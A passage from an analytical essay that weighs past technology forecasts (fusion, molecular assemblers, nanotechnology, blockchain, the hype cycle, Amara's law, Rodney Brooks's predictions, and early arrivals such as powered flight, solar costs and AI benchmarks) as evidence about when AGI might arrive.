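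Private investors have become much more interested. Inertia Enterprises (2026), which wants to build power plants based on NIF's results, raised $450 million and licensed nearly 200 of the laboratory's patents. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in New Mexico in August (NNSA, 2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to run SPARC, a compact tokamak, in 2027, which is also later than originally planned.

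Fusion has seventy years of measured progress, several working experiments and a lot of new funding, but no one has ever sold electricity from it. Bhabha's predicted date passed 51 years ago. A sceptic about AI can fairly use this history against anyone who treats rising scores as proof that a product is near. It is weaker evidence that the product will never come, because physicists have found no reason why a fusion plant can't work, and the best results are recent.

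### Drexler's assemblers

Nanotechnology was first promoted as a new way to manufacture things. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would position other molecules one at a time. They would be able to build almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves. Drexler thought assemblers would make nearly all goods very cheap and allow doctors to repair individual cells. He also warned that self-copying machines could run out of control. He worked out many of the designs in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). When *Wired* asked several researchers in 1995 when a molecular assembler would exist, Drexler said 2015.

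Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that an assembler would need to control every atom around the reaction site, not only the one it was adding. That would take many tiny "fingers", and there wouldn't be room for them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atoms they carried would tend to stick to them.

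Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the molecules would then bond through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already build complicated molecules precisely without such fingers. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange in December 2003.

Smalley then switched to a different argument. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and chemistry in water can't make steel or crystalline silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water, and argued that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react the way an engineer wants. Drexler answered that his proposal was closer to a factory than to a cell, with conveyors and positioning devices in place of floating molecules.

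The ribosome is a good answer to Smalley's argument about fingers, but it doesn't show that a dry machine could build a wide range of hard materials. Drexler had calculations to support that claim but no device. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet predict with confidence what such systems might achieve, and it recommended experiments.

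Work on general-purpose molecular assemblers received little funding. Researchers have learned to move single atoms with the tip of a microscope and to fold DNA into chosen shapes, but as of 2026, no one has built anything like such an assembler. The field has never had a measure of progress like fusion's triple product, so it is hard to say whether researchers are a tenth or nine tenths of the way there.

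For this reason, assemblers fit poorly in any class of failed technologies. They probably wouldn't pass the test suggested earlier, which requires full-time teams at more than one organisation and a majority of specialists who think the goal is possible. They are a good example of a bold promise that produced nothing by its deadline, but they offer little evidence about what happens after large companies spend heavily on an idea.

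### How nanotechnology came to mean materials

By 2024 the US government had spent about $40 billion on what it called nanotechnology, very little of it on assemblers. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, with a first-year budget of nearly $500 million. He spoke of materials ten times stronger than steel and of detecting tumours only a few cells in size. The programme's managers defined nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), where materials often have unusual properties. This definition could cover most of chemistry and much of electronics and biology.

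A broad definition of nanotechnology was useful to scientists looking for grants. It also helped them distance themselves from Drexler's self-copying machines, which frightened people. Smalley, who had campaigned for the initiative, complained in the 2003 exchange that Drexler was scaring children.

New forecasts followed the change in meaning. In 2001 the National Science Foundation predicted that products and services using nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015. In 2004 the consulting firm Lux Research predicted $2.6 trillion by 2014.

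The market research firm Lux Research later counted more than $1 trillion of "nano-enabled" products in 2013. By that count, the foundation's forecast would have come true two years early. But the count includes the full price of any product with a nanoscale part, so a car with a nanoscale coating adds the price of the whole car. BCC Research, another market research firm, counted only the nanotechnology itself and got about $23 billion for the same year. The two totals differ by a factor of more than forty, although both methods are defensible.

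The technology behind the smaller figure is real. Nanoscale particles are in sunscreens, television screens and industrial catalysts. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 used fatty particles less than 100 nanometres across to carry mRNA into cells, and people received billions of doses. Leading chips have had features smaller than 100 nanometres since about 2003, although chipmakers would surely have shrunk their transistors without a national initiative.

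A forecaster who lists nanotechnology as a disappointment therefore has to specify which forecast they mean. Drexler's date for assemblers was wrong. The promise of useful new materials has largely come true, and the market forecast was either accurate or too high by a factor of forty. Forecasts of AGI could become similarly hard to judge if companies apply the name to whatever they have built, which is another reason to settle on a definition before the forecast date.

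### Blockchain and a tenth of world output

Unlike fusion and assemblers, blockchain existed before most of the promises about it. A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers share, with rules that let them agree on new entries without anyone in charge. After this worked for Bitcoin, enthusiasts argued that banks, shipping firms and governments would move their records to similar systems to avoid paying intermediaries to keep them.

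The clearest dated forecast is in the World Economic Forum's report *Deep Shift*, published in September 2015. The forum asked 816 executives and experts from the information and communications industry when certain "tipping points" would occur. One was the point at which 10 percent of world GDP is stored on blockchain technology. Fifty-eight percent expected it by 2025, and the average date was 2027. (In the same survey, 78 percent expected a tenth of the cars on American roads to be driverless by 2025.)

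The question is badly framed, because GDP measures what an economy produces in a year and can't be stored. The most natural reading compares the value of all assets on blockchains with a year's GDP. The report put the value of bitcoin at about $20 billion, or 0.025 percent of world GDP, so its respondents were predicting a 400-fold rise in that share in ten years. The $20 billion figure was itself several times too high, since all the bitcoin in existence was worth less than $4 billion that month.

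Cryptocurrencies then had one of the fastest rises in value of any asset. Together they were worth about $4 billion in September 2015 and briefly more than $4 trillion in October 2025, a thousandfold increase. That peak was still less than 4 percent of world GDP, under half of the forecast 10 percent, and the total fell to around $3 trillion by the end of the year. Reaching 10 percent by 2027 now looks very unlikely.

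Blockchain fell much further short of the promises about business records. In December 2017, the Australian stock exchange, ASX, announced that it would replace its system for settling share trades with one based on blockchain-style technology, and it expected to finish around the end of 2020. After several postponements and a critical outside review, ASX stopped the project on 17 November 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. A year later it chose a conventional system.

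TradeLens's problem was instead too little cooperation from the industry. IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched it in 2018 so that carriers, ports and customs offices could share documents about containers. The software worked, and several of the largest carriers joined. But a shared record is most useful when nearly everyone takes part, and many firms were reluctant to depend on a platform partly owned by their biggest competitor. Maersk and IBM announced on 29 November 2022 that they would close TradeLens because it was not commercially viable without wider cooperation.

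A stock exchange already has an operator that its members trust, so it gains little from blockchain, which is designed to remove the need for one. The companies in TradeLens distrusted one another over commercial advantage, a problem that a ledger cannot fix. The two projects show that a working technology can fail to find buyers even when firms as large as IBM are selling it.

Blockchains have found another use in stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. The total in circulation grew from about $5 billion at the start of 2020 to around $300 billion in October 2025, and the United States passed a law to regulate them in July 2025. People use them mainly to trade other cryptocurrencies, but also to send money abroad and to hold dollars in countries with high inflation. This is a real use, but it amounts to much less than a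 tenth of the world economy, and few of the executives in 2015 had it in mind.

### What an average of the three would hide

The 2022 forecasting tournament closed on 31 October. Within six weeks, the ASX and TradeLens blockchain projects had been abandoned and NIF had achieved its first fusion gain above one. A participant who thought that fusion always missed its goals and that corporate blockchain was still on trial was therefore right about both when the tournament closed.

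| | Fusion power | Assemblers | Nanoscale materials | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Electricity by 1975 | A working machine by 2015 | $1 trillion in sales by 2015 | A tenth of world GDP by 2025 |
| Result by that date | None | None | Met or far short, depending on the count | Under 4 percent |
| Does it exist in 2026? | Only as experiments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main obstacle | Difficult physics and very expensive machines | Unproven chemistry and little funding | Mostly a matter of definition | Too few buyers with a need for it |

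If nanotechnology is counted once, the success rate for these cases is 0, 33 or 67 percent, depending on the definitions used. If success means the promised result by the promised date, the rate is zero out of three, or one out of three if the trillion dollars counts. If success means that the technology exists today, the rate is one out of three if nanotechnology means assemblers and two out of three if it means materials.

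An average delay would be no more useful, because it would not describe either fusion or blockchain. Fusion is half a century late and the delay is still growing, while blockchain was never late, because it already worked when executives made their forecasts.

The obstacles are more useful to a forecaster than the rate. Someone who expects AI to follow the path of fusion is predicting that a measured trend will stall, and should be able to name the step that would be too large or too expensive. Someone who compares AGI to assemblers needs to argue that AGI may be impossible by any method now in sight, and to account for companies having spent vastly more on AI. The blockchain case is relevant only to how many firms would use AGI, and gives no reason to forecast a later date for it.

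## The hype cycle and Amara's law

Fusion, nanotechnology and blockchain disappointed in different ways, but many people in business believe that hyped technologies typically go through excitement, disappointment and recovery. Gartner, an American technology advisory firm, draws this pattern as a curve called the hype cycle. According to Amara's law, a shorter version of the same idea, people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If either were reliable, a forecaster could work out where AI is on the curve and what should come next.

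### Gartner's five phases

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the first hype cycle in 1995 for a one-off report. Clients liked it, and Gartner turned it into an annual chart of emerging technologies. The vertical axis stands for expectations and the horizontal axis for time. Gartner divides the curve into five phases:

1. Innovation trigger: a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking, often before anyone has a usable product.
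2. Peak of inflated expectations: publicity produces some success stories and many failures.
3. Trough of disillusionment: early adopters report poor performance and low returns, and interest fades.
4. Slope of enlightenment: more firms learn what the technology is good for.
5. Plateau of productivity: the technology becomes a normal part of business.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgment. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, they gauge confidence in a technology from stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries. All three mostly measure attention. The time axis has no fixed scale, since a full cycle can last from 10 to 30 years. Gartner therefore separately estimates how long each technology will take to reach the plateau, and a forecaster who wants a date has to rely on that estimate.

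A technology's position on Gartner's hype cycle is a poor guide to its future. Deep learning, driverless cars and blockchain were all near the peak in the 2017 chart. Companies soon used deep learning almost everywhere, driverless taxis arrived late and in a few cities, and most corporate blockchain projects closed.

### How many technologies complete the cycle

Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) repeats the common criticism that the curve implies every overhyped technology eventually finds a market. In 2016, the venture investor Michael Mullany of Icon Ventures checked this against Gartner's charts since 2000. Of the more than 200 technologies he counted, only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had appeared early and then moved more or less predictably from one end of the curve to the other. More than 50 appeared in a single year and never again. Of those that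 stayed for several years, about a fifth became obsolete before they reached the mainstream.

Mullany also found that several major technologies had become mainstream without appearing on Gartner's chart. Those omissions matter to Gartner's clients, but they matter less to the past-hype argument, which is only about technologies that attracted hype.

Academic researchers also criticized the model, including Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer in *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010). The curve combines people's expectations with the maturity of the technology, which have no common unit, so a technology can improve steadily while its position on the chart falls. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. They suggested that researchers could study peaks and disappointments without accepting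 the whole model.

The Economist made a broader estimate in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It tracked breakthrough technologies over time and found that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through despondency to wide use, while many others spread without a slump. About six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out. If both figures cover the same technologies, about half of them entered the trough, since the four in ten that came out make up a fifth of the total.

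These counts are closer to the evidence a sceptic needs for the past-hype argument than anything in the rationales of the 2022 tournament. Gartner listed the technologies while people were excited about them, so it could not have chosen them for having failed. A sceptic can use such a list to argue that disappointment often follows hype and that recovery is far from certain. But the charts mix a few very ambitious goals with many business tools. A technology can also disappear from them because Gartner renamed it or moved it to a more specialised chart, so Mullany's 50 single-year entries did not necessarily all fail.

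### Generative AI on the charts

CMSWire lists generative AI, which produces text, images and code, among the technologies at the innovation trigger in August 2021. Gartner placed it at the peak in 2023 and estimated that it would bring major benefits within two to five years. Gartner said in 2024 that generative AI had passed the peak, and in 2025 placed it in the trough on its chart for AI. Fewer than 30 percent of the AI leaders in a Gartner survey said their chief executives were happy with the return on AI investment.

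Generative AI's move into the trough does not show that progress toward AGI is slowing. Gartner moved it because companies had earned less from it than they hoped, which can happen while the underlying models are improving, as they were between 2023 and 2025. If The Economist's estimate is roughly right, being in the trough does not make a recovery likely either, even though the slope comes next in Gartner's cycle.

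Gartner has also treated AGI as a separate technology. Its 2017 chart placed AGI near the start of the curve and more than ten years from the plateau. Analysts made that estimate directly, and it would have meant the same without the curve. The estimate was also for mainstream use, which could come years after the first AGI.

### Who first stated Amara's law

The law is named after Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, but also quotes the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who called a similar saying "a modern maxim" in 1965. Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984, told the writer Matt Ridley that Amara had first stated the idea long before then, probably in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Saffo added that vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s, and that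 Amara considered the idea an observation rather than a law.

The versions differ on what a forecaster most needs to know, which is how long the short run lasts:

| Version | People expect too much within | People expect too little within |
|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1965 | 1 year | 5 or 10 years |
| Amara | "the short run" | "the long run" |
| Bill Gates, 1996 | 2 years | 10 years |
| Ridley | 10 years | 20 years |

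If the head of an AI company promises AGI in five years, the promise is probably too optimistic under Ridley's version of the law but may be too cautious under Licklider's.

In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Ridley estimates that people judge a technology about right 15 years after it appears, but he gives no rule for choosing the starting point. For the internet, he counts from William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*. A forecaster who applied the 15 years to AI could start with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the success of deep learning in 2012 or the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and would expect people to judge AI about right in 1971, 2027 or 2037.

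### A worked example

Suppose people expect a technology's effect to grow by 5 units a year, starting from zero. Its actual effect starts at 1 and doubles every three years, so after t years

expected effect = 5t

actual effect = 2^(t/3)

| Year | Expected effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 15 | 75 | 32 |
| 20 | 100 | 102 |
| 23 | 115 | 203 |

At year 10 the technology has had a fifth of the expected effect and looks like a failure. At year 20 the forecast is almost exactly right, and three years later it is too low by nearly half. Amara's law holds in this example, with a short run of about 20 years.

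The length of the short run depends on the doubling time. If the effect doubled every two years, the short run would end in year 12; if it doubled every five years, in year 38. Someone who knows only that Amara's law is true can't tell which case applies, and so can't use the law to predict when AGI will arrive.

The example also shows that a technology can arrive late and still have a large effect. People expect the effect to reach 50 in year 10 and 200 in year 40, but it reaches 50 late, in about year 17, and 200 early, in year 23. A forecaster who uses the law to argue for a later date therefore has to explain why AGI is more like the milestone at 50 than the one at 200.

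The sceptics in the 2023 debate expected AI's effects to be late and modest, and thought very rapid economic growth before 2070 unlikely. Amara's law doesn't support that forecast, because 2070 was 47 years away, which is the long run in every version of the law that gives a number. The sceptics need other evidence, such as the slow spread of earlier inventions.

The example assumes that the effect keeps doubling, but the effects of many technologies don't. If the effect had stalled at 30, people would have overestimated it in the long run too. Amara's law leaves out such failures. Because it doesn't define how long the short run lasts, a defender can always say that the long run hasn't started, so no failure can disprove the law.

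### Brooks's use of the law against AI predictions

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, made Amara's law the first item in his 2017 MIT Technology Review essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. His main example is GPS. The United States began launching its satellites in 1978, nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s, and first used it in war in 1991. It now helps to synchronise the electrical grid and guide airliners, which its designers never planned. Brooks sees the same pattern of early disappointment and later success in computing, genome sequencing and solar power. Because all of these technologies succeeded, they can't show how often disappointment leads to success.

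Brooks wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing it again, but that they were probably underestimating it in the long term. He expected the long term to be much longer than most people thought, for reasons that don't depend on Amara's law. One is that people see a machine do something and assume it has the general competence of a person who can do the same thing. In 2017, a program that could label a photograph as "people playing Frisbee in a park" could not answer questions such as whether a person can eat a Frisbee, but about six years later chatbots could do so easily.

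He also warned against extending exponential trends. The storage in an iPod costing up to $400 rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If it had kept doubling every year, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. Growth slowed once a device could hold all the music, photographs and videos a reasonable customer wanted. Fusion's triple product stalled for a different reason, which was that the next machine was too expensive. Buyers seem less likely to lose interest in more intelligence, so fusion is the more useful example for an AI sceptic.

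In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, Brooks gives lengths for what Amara left vague:

| Stage | Brooks's estimate |
|---|---|
| From a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer |
| From obscurity to daily coverage in the business press | Sometimes about a year |
| From a well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
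| From mass deployment to a reshaped world economy | More than 50 years |

He thinks people wrongly assume that when one stage moves quickly, the others will keep up. This is more useful than Amara's law because readers can check its numbers. The last two stages matter for AGI's effects rather than its date. The research stage matters for the date only if AGI needs ideas that nobody has yet developed, as Brooks believed in 2017.

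Brooks's list of faded hypes includes nanotechnology, blockchain, the metaverse, IBM's Watson and expert systems. He writes that the ratio of extraordinary hype to extraordinary technologies is "way too high", but doesn't give a figure. When a reader asked whether the stages might be getting shorter, perhaps 10 years instead of 20 to 50, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had also made about every one of his examples. He is right that the person claiming an exception should supply the evidence. But he points out in the essay that copying software costs nothing and needs no new supply chain if the machines already exist, which is one reason AI could spread faster than electricity did.

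### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks has graded his 2018 predictions every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that they have held up well, though he was a little too optimistic overall. Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. A mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settles seven more and leaves 19 open.

His most accurate predictions are about machines that have to work in the physical world. He predicted that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent. He also predicted that no robot would be able to help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. Nobody has yet shown a robot that can do even one of these tasks reliably.

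Most of his predictions only say that something will happen no earlier than a certain year. Such a prediction is correct whether the event happens a year after that date, a century after it or never. Of the 14 entries in his table on robotics and AI, only five include a date by which something should occur, and three of those concern what academics or journalists would say about the limits of deep learning. His high score is therefore good evidence that promoters' dates were too early, but much weaker evidence about how late the technologies will be.

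Brooks claims one important success in AI, his prediction that people would agree on the "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as that thing, but admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. In the same scorecard, however, he describes language models as built on the networks of deep learning, with many more layers. A stricter grader could say that they are still deep learning, which would make the prediction wrong so far.

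Driverless taxis raise a similar problem. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a service that let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo already offers something very close to that. Brooks objects that Waymo's cars rely on remote staff who can tell them what to do in confusing situations, and on gig workers who come to shut doors that passengers leave open. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what companies had promised. The remote staff matter for cost and for emergencies, such as the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco that left Waymo cars blocking junctions. But passengers could ride in a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat well before 2032.

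None of Brooks's 2018 predictions is directly about AGI. The closest are that a robot will seem as intelligent as a dog no earlier than 2048, and that one will understand its own existence as a six-year-old does no earlier than 2050. Brooks's record is strongest on robots, and these two predictions don't rule out software that does most cognitive work much sooner.

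## Technologies that arrived sooner than forecast

Most of the evidence for the past-hype argument comes from people who promised too much too soon. Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake and predicted that a technology would arrive decades later than it did. Several of these forecasters were leading experts, and two later built the technology themselves.

### Powered flight

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903. Wilbur recounted this in a 1908 speech and said he had avoided predictions ever since.

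Wilbur Wright was pessimistic because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested up to 200 wing shapes and found that a standard constant in the lift equation was much too high. This error had been their main obstacle, and their 1902 glider flew well. Wilbur had made his forecast a few months before they found the error, when the inside view looked worst.

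The press was more scornful. In October 1903 a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac at launch. Two days later the New York Times suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need between one million and ten million years to build one that worked. Although the figure was a joke, the doubt was serious, since Langley had $50,000 from the War Department and the best-known project in the country. His failure was good evidence about his own design and launcher, but the Wrights were using a different design and launcher.

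### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had a good argument. Physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them. A hit could release more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed.

Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. James Chadwick had discovered them in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, the year before Rutherford's speech. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, the process would sustain itself. Nobody knew of a suitable atom until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938. Even then, by Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi put the chance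 of a chain reaction at about 10 percent. Fermi's team produced one in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech.

Rutherford gave no date, and he was right about the method he described, but he wrongly treated the limits of that method as limits on the goal. Several teams in the 2022 tournament risked making the same mistake when they argued that AGI was far off because it would need a breakthrough beyond deep learning. A breakthrough can come within a few years, although it usually doesn't.

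A forecaster could class nuclear power as either an early arrival or a disappointment. It arrived early as a scientific achievement but has never become a very cheap source of power. In 1954 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) gives nuclear power as an example of a technology whose costs have risen.

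### Genome sequencing

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished about two years early. The cost of sequencing then fell much faster than people would have expected from Moore's law, which *The real cost of sequencing* describes as the doubling every two years of the number of transistors in a given area of chip. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001. If that cost had halved every two years, it would have been about $3 million in 2011, but it was below $10,000.

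Most of the fall in sequencing costs came after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. *The real cost of sequencing* explains that a long exponential trend is usually a series of S-shaped curves, each produced by a different innovation. One of the tournament teams had warned that AI progress might follow such a curve and slow down. It might, but the overall trend can continue if another method is ready to take over, though not necessarily at the same pace. After 2011, sequencing costs fell more slowly than Moore's law would imply, to about $500 in 2022.

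The optimists' date was roughly right in this case. In 2004 the institute began funding research aimed at sequencing a genome for $1,000 within ten years, and in January 2014 Illumina announced a system that it said could do so. Progress was much faster than the trend line implied.

### Solar power

Solar power provides the best-documented case of experts expecting too little. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams, which all covered how fast the cost of installing solar panels would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year and every one was below 6 percent. The actual fall was 15 percent a year. Compounding over ten years makes the gap much larger:

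| Annual fall in cost | Cost in 2020 of a system that cost $100 in 2010 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | $77 |
| 6% (faster than any projection) | $54 |
| 15% (actual) | $20 |

The 2,905 projections came from only nine teams, so they are not all independent. Modelling teams also intend their projections to show what would follow from certain assumptions, not to forecast what will happen. But governments use them to plan, and the teams published these after 2010, when part of the fall had already happened.

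Way and colleagues trace much of the error to limits that modellers set by hand. Many models included a floor below which the cost of solar power could never fall, and actual costs fell below one floor after another. The modellers added such limits to keep projected solar deployment from growing implausibly fast. Each limit seemed prudent, but all of them made the forecasts more cautious. *Clean technology cost projections*, published in 2025, reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic, so a field can keep making the same cautious error for years.

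A simple rule did much better. Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who proposed it in 1936, relates the cost of a product to the total number ever made:

cost = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b)

Here X is total production so far, C₀ is the cost when production was X₀, and b measures how fast producers learn. If b is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent. In 2010, researchers used this rule to forecast solar costs in 2020, and their forecast was far more accurate than any official projection of the time.

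*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies by making forecasts from past dates as if later data were unknown. Wright's law did best. Later tests covered about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. These results support extrapolating trends much more strongly than fusion's triple product does. But Way and colleagues write that the vast majority of technologies don't improve this way and that their costs stay roughly constant after inflation, so a forecaster has to know that a technology is already improving before relying on the rule.

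Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared rules like these with specialists' judgment in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checking forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. The rules' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the specialists' ranges did, but both approaches underestimated progress. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from CMCC, a research centre involved in the study, reports that the median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. It also notes that the technologies are related and that the period was at most ten years. The same climate policies helped several of them, so the five overestimates are closer to one or two independent surprises.

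### Go and the MATH benchmark

Two months after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before one beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Both men overestimated the wait by a factor of about five, a larger error than Herbert Simon's underestimate of the wait for chess.

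Go programs are now much stronger than any professional, although in 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat one of the best programs by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. AlphaGo had also practised far more than any human, having probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee's life. In 2016, AI researchers gave a median forecast of 17.6 years, or about 2034, for a program to win with only as much practice as a human.

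The clearest numerical miss came from forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021. He paid experienced forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the following years. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022 and 52 percent by the middle of 2025. On 30 June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3 percent, almost the score they had expected for 2025.

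The forecasters also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, but they overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Leading models passed 90 percent on MATH in 2024, and researchers have since moved on to harder problems.

Steinhardt's forecasters were mostly generalists with good records, much like the superforecasters who made similar errors about mathematics in the 2022 tournament. Forecasters with such records can evidently underestimate progress as well as overestimate it, at least on benchmarks.

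### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have forecast a longer list of tasks. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Each of 32 milestones went to a random group of at least 24 of them. Six examples show how uneven the results have been:

| Milestone | Median date in the 2016 survey | What has happened |
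|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Achieved by early 2023 |
| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best student got 90 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | AI systems have begun to prove new theorems |
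| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Missed, and robots were still slow in demonstrations in 2025 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not achieved by early 2023 |

The Putnam result came about 25 years earlier than forecast, though DeepSeek's model worked under different conditions from the students. The forecast date for publishable mathematics also looks far too late, but mathematicians have not yet judged much of the new work.

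Listing only the milestones that arrived early would be misleading. Levermore (2023), writing for AI Impacts, checked all 32 milestones about six and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 had been achieved, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. By his reckoning, eight milestones had passed their median forecast date, and four of those had been achieved. Six of the other 24 had been achieved early. Faster progress than expected in text and code roughly offset slower progress in games and robotics.

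Levermore's judgments are partly subjective, and he gives a range of 7 to 15 milestones. He published two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so a check today would find many more. But the researchers drew up the complete list in advance, and measured against it, AI was about on schedule in early 2023.

The researchers' forecasts also changed between surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Compared with a similar survey in 2022, the predicted dates were earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. The date for proving publishable theorems moved from about 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2045 in 2023, while the date for working out the physical laws of a virtual world moved later, from about 2031 to 2035.

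The same surveys asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for a 50 percent chance stayed at about 2060 from the 2016 survey to the 2022 one, then moved to 2047 in 2023. A 13-year change within about a year suggests that the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised many researchers. It shows that they no longer believed the earlier date, but not that the date was wrong. The wording of the question made a bigger difference than the year of the survey. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a 50 percent chance gave a median of 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities at fixed years implied 34.

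### The aviators who failed

A sceptic can object that these cases, too, are selected by outcome, since they are all famous because the technology came early. Nobody quotes the experts who correctly said in 1850 that flight was fifty years away. A fair reference class for the Wrights has to include the people who tried and failed before them.

Someone who doubted each new effort at heavier-than-air flight from the 1860s on would have been right for forty years. Enthusiasts founded a society to promote it in Paris in 1863, and the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain followed in 1866. Hiram Maxim spent a fortune on a huge steam-powered machine that broke loose from its guide rails in 1894 and never flew freely. Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot of his time, died in a crash in 1896. The French army funded Clément Ader's aircraft but gave up after trials in 1897.

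A forecaster could have applied Davidson's formula to that record. With his optimistic first-year chance of 1/50 and 38 failed years from 1863 to 1901, the formula gives a 2/89, or 2.2 percent, chance of success within the next two years, and the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50 percent until 1988. Wilbur Wright's gloomy forecast of fifty years was more optimistic. The 2.2 percent estimate wasn't unreasonable, since events with a 2 percent chance do happen. But a forecaster who had seen the wind-tunnel results at the end of 1901 should have raised it a great deal, and the number of failed societies wouldn't have helped decide by how much.

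The objection holds against technologies that arrived sooner than forecast as a class, but it is weaker against solar power and the AI surveys, where researchers compared whole sets of forecasts with the results. The best way to answer it is to make the same comparison for technology in general.

### What the retrospective studies found

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel of experts grade all 100 forecasts for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), and the panel judged fewer than half good and timely. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, later reviewed the same forecasts and considered Albright's method reasonable.

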